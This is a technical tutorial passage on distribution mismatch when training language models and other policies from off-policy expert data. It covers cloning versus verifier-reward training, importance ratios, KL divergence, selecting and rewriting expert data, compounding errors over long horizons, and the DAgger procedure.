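# Distribution mismatch when learning from off-policy expert data in reinforcement learning

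## What it means to learn from an expert's data

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned high rewards. Imitation learning starts from a record of somebody else doing the task. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether the human judges the agent's own behaviour or demonstrates the right behaviour. Current practice mixes the two methods. In the pipeline that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, specialist language models learn first from curated examples and then from rewards. A single model then learns from the specialists' scoring of its own outputs.

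The learner is the policy being trained, and the expert is the outside source of demonstrations or outputs. An expert may be a person, a stronger model or an earlier version of the learner. It need not perform well, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows any policy to be the expert. Expert data contains situations and choices that the learner would rarely produce itself. Distribution mismatch is the difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one the learner produces.

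### States, actions and policies

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state and may give a reward. For a robot arm, the state might be joint angles and a camera image, and the action a motor command. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions, and the horizon $H$ is its number of steps.

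Language models fit this scheme fairly naturally. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) takes the state to be the prompt $x$ plus the text written so far, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$, and the action to be the next token $y_t$, a word or piece of a word. The policy $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is then the next-token distribution of a model with weights $\theta$. The next state is the current one with the new token added to the end. Reward usually arrives only when the response is complete, as in the formulation in *Hista and Numca* (2026). The horizon can be very long. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) note in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* that responses often exceed 10,000 tokens.

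Every policy also has a state distribution, $d^\pi(s)$, which is how often it visits each state. When training changes the policy, this distribution changes too. Within a single response, only the model's own tokens change its state, so if two models reach different states from the same prompt, they must have written different tokens earlier. A robot, however, can end up in an unusual state because of something other than its actions, such as a slippery floor.

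It is sometimes easier to treat the whole response as one action, with the prompt as the only state. *CPGD* (2025) distinguishes this response-level view from the token-level one. The response-level view suits small worked examples, but it leaves out everything that happens partway through an answer.

### On-policy and off-policy data

Data is on-policy if the current learner sampled it and off-policy otherwise. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes some consequences of this distinction. Responses that the learner wrote many updates ago are now off-policy. They remain off-policy even if the expert scores them again, because the states still come from an older version of the learner. When the current learner continues an opening that the expert wrote, the opening is still off-policy. "Offline" is a separate term, meaning that training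 uses a fixed collection of data, whoever produced it.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) tests how much stale samples matter by comparing two versions of a procedure that samples solutions to maths problems, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. One version sampled from the initial model, and the other, on-policy version sampled from the current model. They performed about equally early in training, but the on-policy version later did clearly better on both benchmarks. This timing fits a mismatch explanation, because the two sources of samples are nearly identical at first and diverge as the learner changes.

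### The training signals

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning of the expert's actions. Writing $\pi_E$ for the expert, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Minimising this loss raises the probability of each expert action in the state where the expert took it. For language models, this is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

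Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward $J$ of the learner's own outputs. Its basic tool is the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

*DeepSeekMath* writes cloning, the policy gradient, and related methods as one gradient with two adjustable parts, the source of the data and a coefficient on each token. In cloning, the data comes from the expert and the coefficient is always one, so brilliant and mediocre demonstrations get equal weight. In the policy gradient, the data comes from the learner and the coefficient depends on the reward. However, *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) warns against reading supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as an off-policy reinforcement learning algorithm. Rewriting the cloning gradient as a reweighted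 average over the learner's samples helps in thinking about mismatch, but training computes the gradient directly from the demonstrations.

A verifier reward comes from an automatic check, such as unit tests for code or a known final answer in maths:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes the check,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Tulu 3* (2024) gave this approach its common name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward comes from a check instead of a learned model of human preference, and it depends only on whether the response passes.

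GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, turns such rewards into coefficients by comparison. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments, and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes responses that beat the group average more likely and the rest less likely. If every response in the group fails, all the advantages are zero and the rewards provide no learning signal, which is one reason people use expert data on hard problems. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation is larger advantages on questions that the learner nearly always or nearly never gets right.

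When samples come from some other policy $\mu$, the standard correction is the importance ratio,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

which gives more weight to tokens that the learner favours more than the source did. GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by this ratio and clips it to limit the size of an update. Lei and colleagues show that the exact correction is the product of all the ratios from the start of the response up to the current token. The ratio for a single token adjusts for the choice made in a state and ignores how likely the learner was to reach that state at all. Unfortunately the product behaves badly. A ratio of 0.99 at every step, which is hardly any disagreement, multiplies out to about 0.00004 after a thousand tokens. Nor can reweighting supply what the source never wrote. The outputs to which a policy gives non-negligible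 probability are its support, and data from one policy carries no direct evidence about responses outside that support.

The last piece of apparatus is KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and depends on the order of the two. Forward KL averages over the expert's outputs, reverse KL over the learner's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\Big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_E) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_E(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

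Forward KL is large when the learner gives little probability to something the expert does. Cloning minimises forward KL. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that the cloning loss differs from forward KL only by the expert's entropy, which does not depend on the learner. Reverse KL is large when the learner produces things the expert hardly ever would. Song and Zheng illustrate the difference with an expert distribution that has two separate peaks and a learner that can form only one. Under forward KL the learner spreads over both peaks and puts a good deal of probability in the empty middle, while under reverse KL it settles on one peak and drops the other.

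Forward KL corresponds to expert data and reverse KL to the learner's own data when comparing whole responses, but this pairing need not hold token by token. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes the output and the expert scores or corrects each token, and one can compute either divergence at each position. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, point out that the first version of on-policy self-distillation, in which a model with extra information acts as its own expert, uses forward KL on text that the learner wrote.

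### Three kinds of mismatch

Song and Zheng's general objective for matching an expert helps to pull apart things that the word "mismatch" runs together. Without its weighting term, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\mu}\big[\, D\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s^E)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\,\big],$$

where $d_\mu$ is the distribution of states in the training data, $D$ is a measure of disagreement such as KL, and $s^E$ is the situation as the expert sees it, possibly with information missing from the learner's state $s$.

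A mismatch in $d_\mu$, usually called covariate shift, concerns the states visited. The learner trains on the expert's prefixes but then has to continue from its own. Small early differences lead to unfamiliar text, where further errors become more likely and can accumulate. Nie ran a small experiment that separates the source of the states from the source of the actions. Overly aggressive SFT damaged a 0.6-billion-parameter model, lowering its score on grade-school maths from 0.448 to 0.420. Another learner then used the damaged model as its expert, writing its own prefixes and training on the expert's short continuations of them. This learner scored 0.466, well above its expert. It also beat the expert on two tests of general knowledge and truthfulness, but scored slightly below the original undamaged model on both, so part of its lead may come only from avoiding the damage. With one small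 model and gaps of a few points, the result is suggestive at best, but it does show that a learner that supplies its own states need not inherit all of the expert's behaviour.

The learner and the expert can also choose different actions in the same state. Given the same prompt, for example, one might use algebra and the other a diagram. $D$ measures this mismatch in actions. In text generation, the mismatch in actions contributes to the mismatch in states, because a different first line changes the prefix for everything that follows.

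The remaining mismatch arises when the expert has knowledge or abilities that the learner lacks. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses the term "imitation gap" for the case where the expert observes more than the learner. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with five levers, one of them correct. The expert knows which one and nearly always pulls it, but the learner has to find out from noisy feedback. In the expert's data, each pull nearly always repeats the last, so an off-policy learner can pick a lever at random and then treat its own first pull as if the expert had made it. In some settings, it repeated that lever indefinitely and was right one time in five, even after 2,000 pulls. On-policy learners matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

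The same gap appears when a language model acts as its own expert after reading the solution. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, cut off a 1.7-billion-parameter model's attempts partway and let it continue. On attempts that had originally failed, the model reached the right answer 77 percent of the time with the solution in view and 37 percent without it. On attempts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 99 and 95 percent. The expert's advantage therefore came almost entirely on the attempts that had originally failed, where it depended on information the learner will not have. Hossain and colleagues also prove that, under forward KL, a learner without this information can at best reproduce the expert's behaviour averaged over everything the information might have been, so some loss remains however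 long training runs.

A similar difficulty arises when the learner has the same information as the expert but less ability. Much of the theory assumes realisability, meaning that some setting of the learner's weights would reproduce the expert exactly. In practice, small models often seem to fall short of this. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue et al., 2025) found that models of up to three billion parameters do not consistently benefit from training on long reasoning or on the outputs of larger models.

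### One question, two correct methods

In a simple example, one maths question has two correct methods, A and B, and neither is better than the other. The expert always writes A, while the learner writes A with probability 0.01, B with 0.20 and a wrong solution with 0.79.

Cloning raises the probability of A and lowers the probability of every other solution. B becomes less likely along with the wrong solutions, because the loss contains no information about which of the learner's alternatives were correct.

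A verifier reward pushes the learner towards both A and B and away from wrong solutions, but it doesn't distinguish between the two methods, so the learner tends to keep whichever it already favoured. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised update, which raises a pass-or-fail reward while staying close to the current policy, leaves the proportions among correct answers unchanged. B would stay twenty times as common as A. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) find the same conservatism at a larger scale. On-policy reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the starting model in KL, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far away. Real training also uses a limited number of samples, so a learner that writes A once in a hundred attempts will seldom be rewarded for it.

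A discriminator reward comes from a classifier that learns to tell expert outputs from the learner's. It pushes the learner towards A, as cloning does, and an ideal classifier would score B as low as a wrong solution, since the expert writes neither. Unlike cloning, the reward applies only to responses that the learner samples itself, so the learner has to sample A before the reward can reinforce it.

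In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair faulty programs, using human fixes as demonstrations. Training with the verifier reward produced code that passed the tests, but often by rewriting the program from scratch. Cloning and training with only a discriminator reward both produced small, human-looking edits, but neither method improved correctness much. Which result is better depends on whether the user wants working code or a readable patch.

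For any method that uses expert data, we need to know its bias, meaning where the learner would end up with unlimited data and training, and how far that is from the behaviour we wanted. In the example, cloning gives up B. We also need to know how well the result generalises to questions outside the training set, and how training affects skills the learner already had. A learner that has memorised the wording of A may be no better at the next problem. Finally, we need to know how sensitive the method is to the mismatch. If the learner had started out writing A once in a million attempts instead of once in a hundred, training might go on much as before, become very slow, or fail.

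## How far expert data lies from the learner, and whether closer data teaches better

In the example with two correct methods, the learner wrote method A once in a hundred attempts, and that frequency measured the mismatch. We can't measure real expert data this way because a learner will almost never reproduce a solution of several thousand tokens word for word. Researchers instead use rougher measures of how far expert data is from the learner's own output. Some also use these measures to choose or rewrite expert data, believing that learners gain more from material close to what they already produce. Experimental support for this belief is mixed.

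### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap between expert data and the learner is only a matter of style. Li and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on long solutions or on a large model's solutions, the tokens that moved furthest in a learner's ranking were mostly stylistic words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". Experts also differ from one another in style. In *The Signal is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025), three reasoning models' correct solutions to the same problems vary a good deal in wordiness and self-questioning.

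Learners often assign low probability to text from an expert in another model family, but family doesn't reliably predict how probable the text will be. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) used the learner, Qwen-2.5-7B, to score maths solutions from several experts. The average negative log-probability per token was 0.65 for Qwen-3-8B, which is from the learner's own family, and 1.36 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, but only 0.55 for Mistral's Magistral-Small.

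Expert data can also differ from the learner's own output in content. A textbook solution often skips routine algebra. A model that would normally write out those lines gives the result a low probability without them, though the same result might be nearly certain once they are written. An expert with privileged information, such as the answer, can similarly go straight to the right method and leave out the search for it. A more skilled expert may also take a step that the learner would not find however much it wrote.

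Expert data can differ from the learner's own output in several ways, including wording and skill, and a single measure of distance combines them all. The distinction matters because rewording a solution to suit the learner loses little, but a difference in skill is usually the reason for using an expert.

### Probability under the learner

The simplest measure is the average surprisal, or negative log-probability, of the expert's tokens under the learner, which equals the cloning loss for a single response divided by its length. Its exponential is the perplexity. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. The measure requires only one pass of the text through the learner, not the expert's probabilities, so it also works for human writing.

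Like the cloning loss, this score includes the expert's own entropy, which has nothing to do with mismatch. An expert that phrases the same idea in many ways will score as distant even from a learner that imitates it perfectly.

Repetition has the opposite effect on the score, because the learner gives text a higher probability when it has already appeared in the solution. In one solution that Just and colleagues examined, the answer 177 appeared three times. The learner gave its last digit a probability of 16 percent at the first calculation, 90 percent when the solution checked the result, and 99.99 percent in the final answer. Repeating an error also makes it more probable. In the sentence "1+1 is 3, so the answer is 3", the first 3 had a probability of 4.9 percent and the second 97.7 percent. A long solution that keeps restating itself can therefore seem familiar to the learner regardless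 of how good its reasoning is.

Step length also affects how probable a solution appears to the learner. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, collected 16,000 solutions to 800 maths problems from four models and ranked them by average log-probability per token under a smaller model. The ranking favoured solutions with long steps. The first token of a step usually has low probability because the argument could go in several directions there, and in a longer step that token has less effect on the average. An eight-token step beginning "But again" averaged −2.15 per token, while a 67-token step with the same opening averaged −0.41.

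An average can also hide a single very unlikely token. A token with a probability of one in a million adds only 0.014 to the average surprisal of a thousand-token solution, though the learner would almost never produce it by itself. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, therefore look for correct solutions that are also reachable, meaning that the learner could plausibly produce each step. They show the expert one of the learner's failed attempts and ask for several corrections. Among those with the right answer, they keep the one whose first eight sentences after the mistake have the highest average log-probability under the learner. They ignore later sentences because almost any continuation becomes easy to predict once the mistake has been corrected. The method had higher average accuracy than competing methods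 over five maths benchmarks for both learners they tried. However, it also adapts the expert's prompt to the kind of mistake, which may account for some of the gain.

### KL divergence, importance ratios and support

KL divergence removes the expert's entropy from the score, but computing it requires the expert's probabilities as well as the learner's. These don't exist for human text and are unavailable for many commercial models. When both models are open, KL can show how large the mismatch is. In *Jackpot*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on responses written by a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They report that the KL between two different models is often ten times the KL from using slightly outdated samples or a quantised copy, which stores the same weights at lower precision. Training collapsed when they did not correct for the mismatch.

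Because KL averages log-ratios, rare tokens barely affect it, even when two models disagree enormously on them. Suppose the source gives some token a probability of one in a million and the learner gives it one in a thousand, while they agree on the relative odds of everything else. KL is then about 0.006 or less in either direction. But the token's importance ratio is 1,000, which alone halves the effective sample size, the number of on-policy samples that would give an equally precise estimate. Chen and colleagues point to such spikes in the ratio as a practical problem in vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens.

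Small disagreements do even more damage when a response is long. Take 1,000 independent tokens, and let the log of each importance ratio have a standard deviation of 0.1, so that most ratios lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The variances add, so the log of the product has variance $1{,}000 \times 0.1^2 = 10$. If the product $w$ is lognormal, meaning that its log follows a bell curve, then the effective sample is

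$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N} = \frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = e^{-10} \approx \frac{1}{22{,}000}.$$

Under the lognormal model, about 22,000 responses from the source would be worth one generated by the learner, even though the KL is only 0.005 per token, which most people would call a close match. The weights must average one, but the typical weight is near 0.007, so a few responses with enormous weights dominate the estimate. With the same disagreement per token over 100 tokens, the effective sample size would be 37 percent of the number of responses. The calculation probably understates the problem in real data, where disagreements tend to cluster and rare tokens produce more extreme ratios than the model predicts.

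Training methods can avoid most of this variance by weighting each token by its own ratio alone, but this leaves the prefixes uncorrected. With $\mu$ as the source, the reweighted data follows $\mu(y_{<t} \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. If the expert opens with algebra 90 percent of the time and the learner 10 percent, the reweighted data describes how the learner would continue if 90 percent of solutions opened with algebra. Even a model's own samples have a smaller version of this problem, because the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, as *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discusses.

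The importance ratio may be impossible to compute for expert data. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *RL-PLUS* that the policy behind an external dataset is usually unknown, and that substituting the learner's earlier probabilities for that policy's gives a systematically biased estimate.

The spread of the ratios also does not show whether outputs are missing from the data. In the example with two methods, the expert always writes A and the learner writes it with probability 0.01, so every expert sample has a weight of 0.01. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 100 percent of the actual one, even though the data contains nothing about the other 99 percent of the learner's behaviour. The only warning is that the average weight is 0.01 instead of one, and the common practice of rescaling weights to sum to one removes this warning.

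Support can also fail in the other direction, when the learner hardly ever produces what the expert does. A language model gives every token some probability, so in practice whether a probability is negligible depends on the number of attempts. If a learner writes A once in a hundred times, it has a 47 percent chance of writing it at least once in 64 attempts. If it writes A once in a million times, that chance falls to about 1 in 16,000.

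### Choosing responses the learner already favours

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, directly tested whether closer data teaches better. They took about 80,800 coding, maths and logic questions, gathered responses from models of various sizes and families, and filtered them by their answers. For each question, they kept the responses with the highest probability under the learner and fine-tuned on those. They compared this with fine-tuning on the dataset's original responses, on responses from Llama-3.1-405B alone (the strongest expert in the pool), and on three times as many responses picked at random. The table gives average scores on coding and maths benchmarks.

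| Learner | Original responses | Strongest expert | Three times the data | Most likely responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

Selection gave the best score for every learner, and tripling the data lowered the score for three of the four. But some of the gaps are suspiciously large. On one maths benchmark where the model answers by writing a program, the Qwen learner scored 66.3 after selection and 22.8 after training on the tripled data. That difference may reflect the format of the answers as much as mathematical ability.

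A second experiment used 350,400 instructions from existing public datasets and varied only the responses. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.9 with the most likely responses, 32.8 with random ones and 30.8 with the least likely. The other two learners showed the same order. The published table labels the row for the least likely responses "Highest", apparently by mistake.

Just and colleagues found that solutions the learner considers more likely teach it better when they come from one expert, but not when comparing different experts. They divided the solutions of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, into thirds by their average log-probability under a Qwen learner. The learner's accuracy was 0.353 before training. It was 0.320 after training on the least likely third, 0.349 after the middle third and 0.382 after the most likely third, so the least likely solutions made it worse. But when they compared three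 experts, Qwen3-32B's solutions had the highest probability and produced the worst learner.

Flaws in the measure probably explain much of this reversal. One expert's solutions are similar in length, repetition and step structure, so differences in their probability can reflect the reasoning. Those habits vary between experts, and can affect probability more than the reasoning does. Just and colleagues instead score each step given only the question and a few preceding steps, so that earlier repetition counts for less. With fine-tuning sets of only 817 examples, a 32-billion-parameter learner reached 0.726 using this method, compared with 0.651 for random selection and 0.632 for selection by whole-response probability. Wang and colleagues later found that step-by-step scoring also favours long steps, and improved on its average accuracy by about 6 percent just by leaving out each step's first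 token.

Yang and colleagues ran a broader comparison with eleven experts, five learners and 5,000 maths problems. The experts that taught best were often not the strongest. Qwen-3-235B-Thinking scored 91.2 itself, and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 45.0 after training on its data. Qwen-3-8B scored only 82.5, but the same learner reached 52.0 with its data. The most familiar data did not give the best results either. The learner scored 47.6 with data from Magistral-Small, the closest of the experts mentioned earlier, and 42.7 with data from the distant GPT-OSS-20B.

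They propose looking at a token's rank as well as its probability. A token with a probability of 10 percent may still be the learner's second choice, in which case it is new but within easy reach. Their rank-surprisal ratio divides the total rank of a solution's tokens by their total surprisal:

$$\text{RSR}(y) = \frac{\sum_t \min(\text{rank}_t,\, 100)}{\sum_t -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

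The best solutions under this measure have a low ratio, because their tokens have low probability under the learner but still rank high among its predictions. The ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the learner's later performance, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone.

Yang and colleagues then chose one solution per problem from 33 candidates. Compared with random choice, picking the solution with the lowest surprisal changed scores by 3.2 points for the largest learner and by −0.6 to 1.4 points for the other four. Picking the solution with the lowest ratio raised scores by 6.4 to 8.4 points. This is fairly strong evidence against choosing data from a mixed pool by familiarity alone. The case for this particular formula is weaker, since each correlation is based on only eleven experts and the average falls to 0.70 if the cap on rank is 50 instead of 100. The best expert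 may also differ when the learner writes the text and the expert only scores it.

### Small learners and strong experts

Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on solutions to the same 7,500 maths problems. One comparison was between long, reflective solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview and short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters scored 4.7, 7.1 and 3.1 points higher when trained on the short solutions. Qwen models with 7 billion or more did better with the long solutions, by 13.7 points at 32 billion. For Llama models, the switch came between 3 and 8 billion.

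The expert's size mattered less. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen learner scored 20.4 with a 3-billion-parameter expert and 16.9 with a 72-billion-parameter one, but the difference was under a point for the 1.5-billion-parameter learner. The 3-billion-parameter learner scored 39.4 with the small expert and 39.7 with the large one, so it gained no advantage from the small expert's data, even though that expert was the same model as the learner and its data was about as close as possible.

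Some of these differences are fragile because they depend partly on a few test problems. Each problem on AIME, a maths competition test, is worth 3.3 points on that benchmark, and two such problems account for 1.3 of the 3.1 points by which short solutions beat long ones at 3 billion parameters. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because long solutions are harder to follow as well as less familiar. A small model specialised in maths showed a smaller gap than a general model of the same size, which suggests that prior knowledge matters too.

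The 3-billion-parameter learners did best when trained on a mixture of long and short solutions. With one part long to four parts short, the Qwen learner scored 45.9, against 43.4 for short solutions alone and 40.3 for long ones alone. If closeness were all that mattered, adding the long solutions should have lowered the score.

### Rewriting the expert's answers

Another option is to keep the expert's solution but reword it. In the usual method, the learner receives the question and the expert's solution, then rewrites the solution in its own words. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* points out that because the learner sees the solution while rewriting it, the new text may be natural for a model that is paraphrasing but still unlikely for one that sees only the question.

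The proposed remedy is to train a rewriter, made up of the frozen learner and a small set of extra weights. It produces ten rewrites for each question. A rewrite gets no reward unless its final answer is right and another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges its reasoning sound. Rewrites that pass get more reward if the original learner assigns them high probability given only the question, and if they differ in meaning from the other rewrites. GRPO trains the rewriter on these rewards. The trained rewriter then produces the fine-tuning data, and the expert's original solution replaces any rewrite that fails the check.

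The experiment used 50,000 maths examples to train the rewriter and another 50,000 for fine-tuning. Each cell below gives the average maths score followed by the average score on general tests.

| Learner | Before training | Expert's own solutions | Rewrites from a fixed prompt | Rewrites from the trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.4 / 27.3 | 15.4 / 22.6 | 13.8 / 23.8 | 15.1 / 25.9 |
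| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.9 / 45.2 | 21.8 / 37.3 | 19.8 / 40.3 | 21.1 / 43.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.6 / 40.5 | 15.4 / 32.8 | 13.8 / 35.4 | 16.5 / 37.6 |

For both Llama models, the expert's own solutions taught slightly more maths than any rewrite did. The trained rewriter helped mostly with the general scores, which fell much less. Moving the data closer mainly protected the learner's existing abilities, which fits the link Shenfeld and colleagues draw between forgetting and KL divergence from the starting model. For the 3-billion-parameter model, training the rewriter without the reward for likely text lowered the general score from 43.2 to 39.4, while removing the reward for diversity instead lowered the maths score from 21.1 to 20.2.

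Training this rewriter took 38 GPU-hours, compared with about 6 for the fine-tuning, though a rewriter trained on maths also worked well on logic and medical questions. About a quarter of its maths rewrites failed the check. These were probably mostly the harder problems, in which case the learner still received the expert's unaltered text where the gap was widest. The accuracy of the reasoning check is also uncertain, because nobody has compared the judge's verdicts with human readers' verdicts.

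### The cost of staying close

The cloning loss itself shows why very familiar data teaches little. Let $z_j$ be the learner's raw score for token $j$ before it converts the scores into probabilities. For an expert token $y_t$ in state $s_t$,

$$\frac{\partial\,[-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)]}{\partial z_j} = \pi_\theta(j \mid s_t) - \mathbb{1}[j = y_t].$$

If the learner gives the expert's token a probability of 0.99, the gradient raising that token's logit has a magnitude of 0.01, compared with 0.90 at a probability of 0.10. If the training data is the learner's own unfiltered outputs, the expected gradient is zero. Keeping only the correct outputs restores a training signal, but that signal can only reinforce outputs the learner already produces some of the time.

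In the example with two correct methods, selecting by probability from a pool containing both would choose B, which the learner writes twenty times as often as A. The learner would probably become reliable at B quickly. But if A also solved problems on which B fails, the learner would lose the chance to learn that.

Zhang and colleagues met this limit in their own experiments. They fine-tuned a model on expert solutions, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on those. Mistral trained this way scored 15.9 percent on a standard maths benchmark, compared with 18.2 percent when trained directly on solutions from the expert, Llama-3.1-70B. On the larger set of coding, maths and logic questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored more than seven points lower after a similar procedure than after training on the dataset's original responses. They attribute the drops to a loss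 of diversity in the solutions, though errors in the self-written solutions could also have contributed.

*NaturalThoughts* (2025) compared ways to select reasoning data and found that difficult examples requiring long reasoning and varied strategies were the most effective at passing on the expert's abilities. This need not contradict Zhang and colleagues, who held the questions fixed and varied only the responses. One could choose hard questions and then, for each, the correct solution that the learner can follow most easily. This selection would still leave out method A whenever the pool contained an easier method B.

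## How cloned behaviour goes wrong over long sequences

Cloning leaves the learner exposed to covariate shift, however someone selects or rewrites the expert data. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from self-driving cars. A human driver who is braking now was almost certainly braking a moment ago, so a learner that can see the previous action predicts the demonstrations very well by repeating it. On the road, the previous action is the learner's own, so if it brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking. The learner's error rate on held-out demonstrations does not reveal this problem.

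The damage from such mistakes depends on how many steps are left when they happen. Most of the theory therefore concerns how fast a cloned learner's losses grow with the horizon $H$.

### How a small error rate becomes a large loss

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the loss can grow with the square of the horizon. The argument is short if the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose each of the $H$ steps is worth at most one point. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step $t$, measured in the states the expert visits, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $e_t$ over all steps.

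Until its first disagreement, the learner has taken exactly the expert's actions, so it is in states the expert would also have reached. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$. After that the learner may be somewhere the demonstrations never went, and in the worst case it earns nothing for the remaining $H-t+1$ steps, counting the mistaken one. Adding up the possible losses gives

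$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi_\theta) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} e_t\,(H-t+1) \;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H} e_t \;=\; H^2\epsilon.$$

In ordinary supervised learning, one wrong prediction doesn't change the next input, so the expected loss would be $H\epsilon$. The extra factor of $H$ arises because a mistake can add loss at every later step.

Take $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 100 steps. If each mistake costs only the step on which it happens, the learner loses one point out of 100 on average. If the first mistake ruins everything after it, the learner earns the point for step $t$ only when it has made no mistake so far, which has probability $0.99^t$. Its expected score is then

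$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.99^t \approx 62.8,$$

a loss of about 37 points. The growth is easier to see with a smaller error rate. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, the expected loss is 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it.

Some cases fall in between. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula for a sequence-prediction task that gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps at an error rate of 0.01. The formula fits a learner for which each slip inverts all later outputs until another slip inverts them back.

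The loss is greatest when the errors are concentrated at the start. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) gives an example in which the right first action leads to a state that yields one point per step, and the wrong one leads to a trap that yields nothing. The learner chooses wrongly with probability $H\epsilon$ at the first step and copies the expert perfectly afterwards, so its average error on the expert's states is still $\epsilon$, but it loses $\epsilon H(H-1)$ points on average. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, the learner always falls into the trap and loses all 99 available points, whereas another learner with the same average error rate could lose only one point.

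### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

If the trouble is that the learner never sees the expert act in the states it will actually reach, one remedy is to ask the expert about those states. DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced, does this repeatedly:

1. Collect demonstrations from the expert and clone them to get a first policy.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
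3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add these state-action pairs to the dataset, keeping all the earlier ones.
5. Train a new policy on the whole dataset and return to step 2. After the last round, keep the policy that does best in validation.

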